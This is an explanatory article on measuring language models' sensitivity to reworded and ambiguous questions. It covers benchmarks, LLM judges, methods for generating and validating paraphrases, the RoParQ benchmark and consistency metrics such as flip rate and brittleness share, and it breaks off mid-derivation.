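# How language models handle rephrased and ambiguous questions: measurement and user experience

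## Rephrasing, ambiguity and what a good response to each would be

Users phrase the same question in many different ways, and they often leave out something a language model needs in order to answer it. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out in cinemas across Britain?" and "On what date did cinemas across Britain begin showing the first Harry Potter film?" are the same question, and the answer to both is 16 November 2001. The shorter question "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" is ambiguous, because the film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November and reached ordinary cinemas on 16 November. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) uses almost exactly this short version to show how a question that looks clear can have two correct answers.

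A test of rewording and a test of ambiguity reward opposite behaviour. The substance of the answer should stay the same between the first question and the second. The model may write the date differently or add a sentence about the film, but if it gives 16 November to one user and 4 November to the other, it has misinformed at least one of them. With the short question, the model should let the user know that the answer depends on the reading. It could give both dates and explain each, name the reading it has assumed, or ask which one the user meant.

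A model that replies "16 November 2001" to all three users is consistent but misses the ambiguity in the third user's question. A model that asks all three whether they mean the premiere or the general release looks careful to the third user but asks the other two a needless question. The amount that answers change when questions change is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and the tester has to know beforehand which changes ought to matter.

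### From prompt to answer

The prompt is all the text given to the model, including the question, any instructions and any earlier conversation. The model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Sampling means picking the token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The film opened in cinemas on", the model gives the correct date, "16", a probability of 80% and the wrong date, "4", a probability of 20%. With sampling, the same prompt will then lead to the wrong date in about one run in five.

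Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the 80–20 split becomes roughly 94–6, and at T = 2 it flattens to 67–33. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts ought to produce identical answers.

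Identical prompts often get different responses, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace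 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a measure of consistency should not treat every difference in wording as a different answer.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical, but in a separate speed test the best version took 42 seconds to do a job that took the standard software 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Testers who rent a model over the internet usually cannot make this change themselves.

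If a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, the change in wording may be the cause, or the answers might have differed even if the first wording had been sent twice. In *Brittlebench*, a Meta study of wording sensitivity, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each version of each question once, so they treat the variation they found as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

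### Benchmarks and judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each with a reference answer, and a rule for scoring. The tester puts every item into a template, collects the model's answers and reports the share that are right. MMLU, for example, covers academic and professional subjects with multiple-choice questions. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) makes the usual points that such tests are standardized, repeatable and easy to compare across models, but mainly measure capability under fixed conditions. These conditions normally include a single wording for each item, so the score doesn't show whether a model would have done as well with another.

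Scoring against one reference answer also assumes that the question has one reading, but often it has more. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real benchmark item whose reference answer is Manchester City. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which was scored as an error, although the question does not specify the championship, the year or the measure of wealth. The team used a language model to look for such questions in four popular benchmarks and flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in each. These percentages are rough, because the classifier was right on only about three-quarters of the questions used to check it. Even so, a good part of what looks like ignorance on these benchmarks may be a different reading of the question.

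A few lines of code can mark multiple-choice items by comparing the model's letter with the right one. Free text is harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference. For example, "It opened on the 16th, in November 2001" gives the same date as "16 November 2001", but the two strings match poorly. Testers therefore often use an LLM judge, a second language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the answer under review, and returns a verdict or a score. Judges can also check the test material. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether their altered questions still had the same answers as the originals. It agreed with human experts in 94% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 89%. That is a good result on a narrow yes-or-no question, but judges may not do as well at marking long answers. Because a judge is itself a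 language model, its verdicts can also vary with the wording of its prompt and from run to run.

### When two questions are the same question

Under Romanou and colleagues' practical criterion, a change preserves a question's meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Any such change is a rewording in the broad sense, but it helps to distinguish the kinds because models react to them differently. Typing errors tend to reduce recent models' accuracy more than paraphrases do.

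| Change to the question | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "On what date did cinemas across Britain begin showing the first Harry Potter film?" | 16 November 2001, as before |
| Typing errors | "Wen did the frist Harry Potter film come out in cinemas acros Britain?" | 16 November 2001, as before |
| Layout | The original words, with the label "QUESTION" above them or extra blank lines around them | 16 November 2001, as before |
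| Ambiguity | "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" | An answer that takes account of both dates, or a question back |
| Underspecification | "When did the film come out?" | A question back, unless earlier conversation settles which film |

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases even though they have no words in common, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning and leave every other word unchanged. Whether two sentences are paraphrases often depends on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean nearly the same thing when the speaker has one dog, but replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" in a sentence about disliking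 chihuahuas changes its meaning, because the sentence then applies to every breed.

The Harry Potter question has this problem. Someone paraphrasing it might replace "come out" with "premiere", which means nearly the same in casual speech. But this changes the correct answer from 16 November to 4 November, so a model that correctly changes its answer will look unstable. If the question asked only for the year, the answer would stay the same. Whether two wordings are equivalent therefore depends on how precise the answer must be, so comparing the wordings alone is not enough.

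Small mechanical edits can also change a question's meaning. Romanou and colleagues found only five failures when the judge checked 2,400 altered questions, but these involved words that express logic or quantity. Splitting up "greater than" or deleting a short word such as "of" or "to" can change a question's logical structure. For example, deleting "to" from "the price rises to 20 dollars" makes 20 dollars the size of the increase instead of the new price.

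### Ambiguous and underspecified

An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. An underspecified request leaves out information the model needs to choose or produce a good answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents on long office and programming tasks, distinguishes the two roughly as follows: each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a potentially complete answer, whereas a request missing critical information cannot succeed until somebody supplies it. Huang and colleagues instead treat ambiguity as one form of underspecification. Their category includes "what's the capital?", which lacks a country; a question about "the Giants", which could mean a football or baseball team; and a request for the "best" smartwatches, which gives no standard for "best". Both usages are reasonable, but they produce different counts,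 so anyone comparing two published percentages should check which one the researchers used.

Removing a detail does not always make a request unclear. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the ages, it becomes "Find me all users", which is a clear request for something else. People also sometimes leave out a detail because they don't care about it. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, distinguishes this indifference from cases where the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to infer it from context. A user who says "use any reasonable color scheme" has invited the model to choose, and asking which colors to use would waste their time.

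Some ambiguity is visible in the wording itself. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example "Who won?" and distinguishes such questions from those whose ambiguity depends on knowledge. The short Harry Potter question is of the second kind. Its grammar does not reveal the ambiguity, and a model that has never encountered the date of the premiere has no reason to treat the question as ambiguous. A model can therefore miss an ambiguity through lack of knowledge as well as inattention, and a test score alone does not distinguish between the two.

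*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how deep research agents, which search for sources and write long answers from them, respond to incomplete questions. It labelled their responses "unaware", "assume" or "ask". An unaware system answers the short Harry Potter question with a single date and no comment. An assuming system says it assumes the user means the cinema release. An asking system asks the user which release they mean. "Unaware" was the most common label for every agent in the study. Some of those cases may have been harmless, since an agent can correctly guess what a mildly incomplete question means without mentioning that it guessed.

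### Where the tests came from

Researchers studied ambiguity and rephrasing separately. Min and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than half of a sample of real Google search questions had several valid answers. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns expressing 38 factual relations, and checked whether a model completed paraphrased patterns with the same fact. BERT-large, a leading model of the time, did so for about 61% of pairs. The researchers measured consistency separately from correctness, because a model can be consistent and still wrong. A dummy program that always gave the most common answer scored 100% for consistency and 23% for accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied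 only the template's layout, such as its colons, spacing and capital letters. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points, while the median difference across their tasks and models was 7.5 points.

### A correct answer, a correct user, a satisfied user

All these tests grade the model's answer. Whether the user learns the right thing and whether the user is satisfied are separate outcomes. Suppose a model answers the short Harry Potter question with "16 November 2001", which matches the reference answer. The model scores a point, but the user was writing about the premiere and is now satisfied with the wrong date.

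The first gap can be very large. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name the relevant conditions. Three language models, given the full text directly, named at least one in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group using search engines or any other method they chose. The transcripts show both problems from the start of this section. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the opening message left out relevant information, and two users who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words got opposite advice. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the difficulty isn't limited to medicine. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*,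 turned 396 MMLU questions into conversations between people and models, and found that a model's accuracy alone didn't predict the accuracy of a person and model working together.

User satisfaction often depends on things other than factual accuracy. *UXBench* (2026) builds its test cases from the logs of a large Chinese assistant and its users' feedback signals. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a similar benchmark for longer conversations, only 6.8% of the cases are factual errors, while 63.8% involve wordiness, misread intentions or unfinished tasks. The first figure probably understates how common factual errors are, because users don't complain about errors they don't notice.

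Instructions that make a model more accurate can also make users less satisfied with it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of standing instructions. After a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the model ended with the right one 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, compared with 59.6% with no special instructions. People who talked to the more accurate version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. But the accuracy figures come from a benchmark and the ratings from conversations about matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so the experiment does not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions also changed the model's manner as well as its readiness to agree, and the change in manner may explain the lower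 ratings.

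## Writing rephrased versions of a question that keep its meaning

Testing a model on rewordings requires several versions of each item that all have the same correct answer. The tester chooses the items, decides which part of the prompt to vary, generates rewordings, and discards any that change the correct answer. These steps should come before the tester sees any answers from the model under test. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to inspect only the rewordings that the model got wrong and remove the faulty ones. This can only raise the score, because faulty rewordings that the model got right would stay in.

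### Choosing the items and the part to vary

Each question should have one reasonable reading and an answer that the tester has verified. If a question is ambiguous, a new wording may change how the model reads it, and the changed answer then reflects a fault in the question.

A tester can change the instructions, the question or the answer options in a multiple-choice prompt. One new instruction template works for every item, so a person can check it by hand. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, used four paraphrases of the instructions given to LLM judges. Rewording the questions requires new text for every item but is closer to what users do. The safest way to change the answer options is to reorder them and update the answer key to match, as Choi (2025) did in *RoParQ* with eight random orders. Paraphrasing the options is riskier because a small change can make a wrong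 option right. If the tester changes two parts at once, either could be the reason the model's answer changes.

An example item is "Which planet takes the longest time to orbit the Sun?", with the options Mercury, Earth, Jupiter and Neptune. The answer is Neptune, which takes about 165 years. The table shows the question rephrased by six methods, along with two versions that the tester must reject.

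| Method | Reworded question | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Which planet needs the longest time to circle the Sun? | Yes |
| Grammatical rule (question to command) | Name the planet that takes the longest time to orbit the Sun. | Yes |
| Free paraphrase by a language model | Of the following planets, which has the longest orbital period? | Yes |
| Wording from a person | which planet has longest year | Yes |
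| Typing errors | Whcih planet takes the longset time to orbit the Sun? | Yes |
| Search for damaging wordings | Which of these planets is it whose circuit of the Sun no other planet's exceeds in duration? | Yes, though few people would write it |
| Careless synonym | Which planet takes the longest time to rotate? | No, the answer is now Mercury |
| Careless free paraphrase | Which planet, being the farthest from the Sun, takes the longest time to orbit it? | No, it gives the answer away |

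### What speaks for each method

Synonym substitution changes only a word or two, so if the model's answer changes, the tester knows why. But synonyms depend on context: as Wahle points out, "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about tying up a boat. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reword sentences under tight instructions, and people judged 4,452 of the results. A valid rewording had to follow the instruction, sound natural and keep the meaning. Only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym versions passed, but because it wrote up to five per sentence, 98% of sentences got at least one valid version.

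Rephrasing a sentence with a grammatical rule, such as changing active to passive, keeps most of its words. This isolates the effect of grammar, but language models apply such rules badly. In the same study, people accepted only about 33% of GPT-4o's changes between active and passive and 39% of DeepSeek's. Most of the errors were failures to follow the instruction, such as replacing a word with a synonym, so many of the rejected sentences may have kept their meaning.

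Free paraphrase, where a language model rewrites the question however it likes, is the easiest method to use at scale. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that a model refused to paraphrase only 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions. But the tester doesn't choose what changes, and different changes can have opposite effects. On MMLU's "global facts" questions, Chataigner and colleagues found that free paraphrases raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B by 2.4% relative to its original score, while deliberately formal ones lowered it by 4.4%. Testers can see such differences if they record what kind of rewording each paraphrase uses.

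Rephrasings written by people are the closest to real use and the most expensive. The best way to collect them is to describe a situation instead of showing a finished question, because people tend to copy the words in front of them. For UQV100, a collection of search queries, 263 crowd workers read short descriptions of 100 information needs and typed what they would search for. They produced 10,835 queries, of which 5,744 were distinct.

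Software can easily add typing errors to thousands of questions, usually without changing their meaning. But the tester has to decide how many errors to add, and that number largely determines how much damage the errors do.

### Checking that the answer is unchanged

A common automatic check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software compares the embeddings of the two wordings and accepts the pair if their similarity exceeds a threshold, often 0.75 or 0.80. This catches paraphrases that change the subject, but it is much less reliable for the "rotate" version above, because that version is still about slow planets and shares most of its words with the original.

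*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes three checks of whether its prompts were equivalent. The average embedding similarity between the prompts was 0.93, and three language models rated their similarity at 79% to 84%. Three people then judged whether the two prompts in each pair set the same task. This last check is the useful one, and the equivalent for a benchmark item is to have someone answer the reworded question without seeing the answer key, then compare their answer with the key.

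An LLM judge can do most of the checking if the tester first measures its errors on a hand-checked sample. The sample should cover every kind of rewording, because error rates differ widely between them. When Chataigner and colleagues compared their automatic filters with human verdicts, 93% of the formal rewordings that the filters accepted were valid, but only 43% of the accepted changes between active and passive were. Human verdicts are imperfect too, and on synonym versions two annotators agreed only a little more often than chance would predict.

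The checker must also look for added information, even when the correct answer stays the same. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) rewrote benchmark questions to include context that did not contain the answer, and accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on average. Such rewrites may help users, but in a rewording test they would make the model look sensitive to wording when it had received more information.

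When every candidate rephrasing of an item fails, the tester should write another or drop the item for all models, and report how many items were dropped. Chataigner and colleagues instead used the original sentence again. An unchanged sentence can hardly produce a different answer, so this makes models look more consistent than they are.

### RoParQ

RoParQ (Choi, November 2025) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings. Choi began with about 142,000 questions from MMLU, ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MathQA (word problems). Choi then removed questions that came with a passage, had blanks to fill in, had more than three sentences or fewer than ten words, or didn't end in a question mark, which left 31,610. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question, with instructions to keep the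 meaning exactly the same and add nothing. Both models were given the answer options and the correct answer.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B then answered all three wordings of each item with the options in eight different orders, giving 24 answers per item. Choi called a wording "perfectly correct" if the model was right in all eight orders, and kept the items with one or two perfectly correct wordings. The final benchmark has 10,274 items, about 70% of them from MathQA.

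The consistency measure, XParaCon, starts with the model's accuracy on each wording of an item. The standard deviation of the three accuracies shows how far apart they are. XParaCon averages these standard deviations over all *n* items and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

XParaCon = −log₂( (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n )

Suppose a model answers correctly in all eight orders for two wordings and in four of the eight for the third. The accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5, and their standard deviation is about 0.24. If every item were like this, XParaCon would be about 2.1. Each additional point means the average standard deviation is halved.

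| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: XParaCon | Maths: accuracy | Maths: XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 2.19 | 73.8% | 1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.9% | 3.22 | 86.3% | 3.11 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.2% | 3.27 | 93.4% | 3.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 2.66 | 34.4% | 2.73 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 85.5% | 3.12 | 89.9% | 3.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% | 2.85 | 94.2% | 4.49 |
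| Qwen3-30B | 86.6% | 3.14 | 93.5% | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 3.38 | 91.5% | 4.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 3.43 | 95.9% | 5.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.1% | 3.34 | 94.1% | 4.20 |

Larger models were mostly more consistent, although the small Qwen3-4B came second on maths. XParaCon needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. Mistral-7B was more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B on maths but got only a third of the answers right. A model that is right 96% of the time, meanwhile, can't vary much in its answers.

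The way Choi selected the items is a bigger problem. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a model may well answer the original correctly and be marked wrong on the paraphrase, and Choi selected items that showed this pattern. No separate check of meaning removed such cases, so the benchmark probably contains a larger share of faulty paraphrases than the pool it came from. The selection also puts Llama-3.1-8B at a disadvantage, since Choi kept only items that this model had answered inconsistently. Claude and Gemini were tested on a benchmark they had helped to write. The table is therefore weak evidence about which model is most consistent. All ten models are also now well behind the best current models.

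Choi also trained three of the small models to restate a question and check their answer against the restatement. Llama-3.1-8B's XParaCon rose from 2.19 to 2.63 on general knowledge and from 1.92 to 2.32 on maths, but its maths accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. The trained models also received a new prompt at test time to make this check, so the prompt may account for part of the gain.

### Searching for damaging paraphrases

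A tester can also look for the wordings most likely to make a model fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write such wordings. They used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They trained it on about 7,000 factual questions that an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly.

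In the first stage, a paraphrase scored one point if an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, found that it kept the question's meaning, plus a bonus for differing from the other candidates. In the second stage, the ordinary copy answered each paraphrase. A wrong answer added one or two points to the paraphrase's score, depending on how wrong it was, and a correct answer reduced the paraphrase's score to zero. A paraphrase that changed the meaning scored zero in both stages.

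Yu and colleagues then tested the paraphrases on eight models. They counted only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording, so the results exclude changes from wrong to right. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, Qwen2.5-3B answered a single paraphrase incorrectly in 48% of cases and at least one of five paraphrases incorrectly in 87%. For GPT-5, the strongest model tested, the figures were 6% and 15%. GPT-5 did worse on SimpleQuestions, a set of plain factual questions, at 10% and 26%.

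The training may matter less than the instructions. Yu and colleagues told every paraphraser to use "confusing stylistic patterns" and suggested, for example, double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. With the same instructions, DeepSeek-V3 caused about as many errors as the trained model, even though it had no special training for the task. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions, a single paraphrase from DeepSeek-V3 caused an error in 51% of cases, compared with 46% for the trained 3-billion-parameter model and 30% for that model before training. Training therefore brought the small model roughly up to the level of a far larger one, but a tester who already has access to a large model may not need to train a small one.

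Mistakes by the judge matter especially in such a search. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the trained model's first paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while people accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. If the judge accepts a few paraphrases that change a question's meaning, these are more likely than the rest to be counted as errors, and five paraphrases per question give five chances for this to happen. This hardly matters when the error rate is 48%, but it could explain a good part of GPT-5's 6%.

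A search of this kind can find a damaging wording but can't measure how often users would type one, and few would ask a factual question in nested double negatives. The paraphrases may still be useful for training. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them, the share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly under every wording rose from 6% to 17%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one wording fell from 38% to 35%.

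### Are machine paraphrases easier than what people type?

Most rewording tests use paraphrases written by language models, which look quite different from what users type. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries to a Danish question-answering system with machine-written ones. The real queries had a median length of 5.5 words, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversational versions had a median of 14. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and RoParQ's ten-word minimum would exclude most of them. In programming, *RealSWE* (2026) found that 88% of real requests contained only the most basic information, as in "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7% of the prompts in two standard coding benchmarks.

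Some of this untidiness is missing information, which belongs in a test of underspecified requests. A rewording must keep enough information to have the same answer, which limits how short and careless it can be. But language models also tidy up wording that they could have left alone. When Chataigner and colleagues sorted their free paraphrases by kind, formal style and synonyms were the most common kinds, although the sorting was rough. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts compared sentences before and after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them and found that 52% of the taboo sentences had become merely informal.

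Language models also write queries using knowledge the searcher wouldn't have yet. For *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026), Ma, Wanyan and colleagues had eight models write 77,004 queries from the UQV100 descriptions and compared them with the human ones. One description concerned a friend who might have caught mad cow disease. People searched for its symptoms in humans, while a model's query included "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term the searcher would probably learn only from the results. Such terms made up about 7% of the meaningful concepts in the machine queries and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The true share may be lower, since people confirmed only 68% of the flagged terms they checked, and two of the five prompts deliberately supplied material from relevant documents. None of the prompts eliminated the problem, but filtering the queries afterwards removed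 99% of the flagged cases. Giving the paraphraser the correct answer, as Choi did, risks the same problem.

The most direct evidence on whether tidier wording is easier for models comes from *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems that decide when to search for documents before answering. Twelve language-technology researchers and graduate students wrote two rewordings for each of 600 questions, and software produced six other kinds. The human rewordings were shorter and less predictable to the models. In one comparison, QwQ-32B correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions, 59.0% when GPT-5-mini had turned them into statements, 45.8% with machine-made spelling errors and 43.4% with human rewordings. With Llama-3.1-8B, human rewordings produced worse results than the machine-made statements in all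 18 combinations of dataset and method.

The size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is clear. The human rewordings covered 100 questions per dataset and the machine ones 500, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. In another comparison with QwQ-32B and the same dataset, human wording lowered the score by only about four points, from 61.0% to 57.1%. Some of the human rewordings would also fail a strict check that they keep the original meaning. One original question was which of two films had the director who was born earlier. Its rewording begins "Who was born first director of", which calls for a person's name, but the reference answer is a film. The writers had seen the original questions and answers, so even the human rewordings may differ from what someone would type unprompted.

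Other comparisons found little difference, or the reverse. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that instructions paraphrased by people made models about as inconsistent as automatic paraphrases did. With typing errors, the machine versions can be harder. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) used a rule that simulated hitting a neighbouring key in a quarter of all words, and also had people retype questions without seeing what they were typing. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, scored 84.4 out of 100 on the clean questions, 77.0 on the rule's versions and 83.4 on the people's. The rule's versions contained about three times as many errors as the people's. For spoken questions, the human versions were harder. RoBERTa scored 73.6 when people read the questions aloud and 81.4 when a synthetic voice did.

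A model that scores well on machine paraphrases may therefore still score poorly on users' own wording. The surest remedy is to collect a few hundred wordings from the kind of people who will use the system, check their meaning in the same way, and report their results separately. If that is too expensive, a language model can imitate individual users' past wording. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026) did this for product searches. Evaluators saw a user's earlier queries and compared two new ones. When they had a preference, they picked the version written for that user about 66% to 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

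## Calculating how much the wording changes the results

Once the rewordings have passed their checks, the tester runs the model on every wording of every item and marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The table shows an invented test with four items, each worded four ways. A real test needs hundreds of items, but this one is small enough to check by hand.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
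|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Item B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Item C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Item D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 56.25% |

In the formulas below, n is the number of items and V is the number of wordings.

### Accuracy, agreement and rank

Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

Mean accuracy = right answers / (n × V) = 9 / 16 = 56.25%

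If the wordings resemble what users type, this is the best single estimate of how often users will get a right answer. It is the figure to use when choosing a model for people who will phrase questions in many ways.

The spread compares the best wording with the worst:

Spread = highest accuracy under any wording − lowest accuracy under any wording = 75% − 25% = 50 points

The spread helps a tester decide whether it is worth choosing a template carefully. It is meaningful only if the wordings in each column share something, such as a template or a kind of typing error. If someone paraphrased each item separately, wording 2 of item A is unrelated to wording 2 of item B, and the differences between columns are mostly due to chance.

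Worst-wording accuracy counts only the items that the model gets right every time:

Worst-wording accuracy = items right under all V wordings / n = 1 / 4 = 25%

Worst-wording accuracy is the measure for uses where one wrong answer could do serious harm, such as questions about drug doses. Here it equals the accuracy of the worst column, but it can be lower. If item C were right under wordings 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 3, the worst column would score 50% and the spread would shrink to 25 points, but worst-wording accuracy would still be 25%. Adding wordings can lower this figure but never raise it, so two models' figures are comparable only if both were tested on the same number of wordings.

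Pairwise agreement is the probability that two different wordings of an item, picked at random, are both right or both wrong. For an item that is right under k of the V wordings:

Agreement = [k(k − 1) + (V − k)(V − k − 1)] / [V(V − 1)]

Items A and D score 1, item B scores 6/12 and item C scores 4/12. The average, about 71%, is an estimate of how often two users who ask the same thing differently will fare equally well.

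The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the result changes. Over all pairs of wordings, it is one minus the pairwise agreement, or about 29%. A tester considering replacing one template with another should calculate it for those two alone. In the example, replacing wording 1 with wording 3 changes no results, while replacing it with wording 4 changes half of them. It also helps to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because only changes from right to wrong hurt users.

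Rank correlation shows whether the wording affects which model comes out ahead. Suppose three other models, P, Q and R, take the same test. Under wording 1 the order from best to worst is P, the example model, Q, R, and under wording 4 it is P, Q, R, the example model. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each model's two ranks, with m standing for the number of models:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [m(m² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × (0 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 60 = 0.4

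A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The result of 0.4 is low, but a tester who only wants the best model would pick P under either wording. Models with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance, so a low correlation among them may mean very little.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so measures based on accuracy do not apply to them. Pairwise agreement and the flip rate still work if the tester compares the chosen options instead of the marks. For example, if a model answers yes, yes, no and unsure to four wordings of a question about whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, one of the six pairs of answers agrees. Comparing options can also reveal changes on factual questions that comparing marks would miss. If item D asks which planet takes the longest to orbit the Sun, and the model picks Mercury, Earth, Jupiter and Earth, all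 six pairs of marks agree because every answer is wrong, even though only one pair of answers matches.

### Splitting the variance

A model's results vary because some items are harder than others and because some wordings of the same item work better than others. We can calculate how much each contributes to the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. When each result is either 1 or 0, the variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the mean accuracy.

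Let yᵢⱼ be the result for item i under wording j, and let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which item i is right. The distance of any result from the overall mean is the sum of two parts:

yᵢⱼ − p = (yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p)

Squaring this and averaging over all the results gives the average square of each part, plus twice the average of their product. The product averages to zero because the distances yᵢⱼ − pᵢ add up to zero within each item. This leaves:

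p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)²

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the variance within items, across wordings, and the second is the variance between items. In the example, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0 for item A, 0.1875 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D, so the within-item variance is 0.109. The between-item variance is 0.137, and the total is 0.246. The brittleness share, a measure Romanou and colleagues introduced in *Brittlebench*, is the first part divided by the total:

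Brittleness share = within-item variance / total variance = 0.109 / 0.246 = 44%

This share helps a developer decide what to fix. If it is high, the developer may want to work on the template or train the model on varied wordings. If it is low and accuracy is poor, the model probably lacks knowledge or skill that rewording won't supply. To combine several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-item variances and the total variances separately, then divide the first sum by the second.

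Within-item variance equals the flip rate over all pairs multiplied by (V − 1)/(2V), so the two measures carry the same information. In the example, the variance is 0.292 × 3/8 = 0.109. The variance also depends on V, the number of wordings. At the same flip rate, two wordings give half the variance that a very large number of wordings would. Brittleness shares from tests with different numbers of wordings are therefore not directly comparable.

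### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a model gets an item right 70% of the time whatever the wording. If the tester runs each of many wordings once, about 70% of the results will be right and 30% wrong, and the within-item variance will be about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If every item were like this, the brittleness share would be close to 100%, even though the wording made no difference. Worst-wording accuracy would also be misleading, because the probability that every answer is right is 24% with four wordings and 3% with ten.

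Suppose the model always gets another item right under 70% of the wordings and always gets it wrong under the rest. The variance across single runs is again 0.21, but here it comes entirely from the wording. The tester can tell the two items apart only by running each wording more than once.

With repeated runs, the variance splits into three parts. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the model is right on item i under wording j, and let pᵢ now be the average of these probabilities over the wordings:

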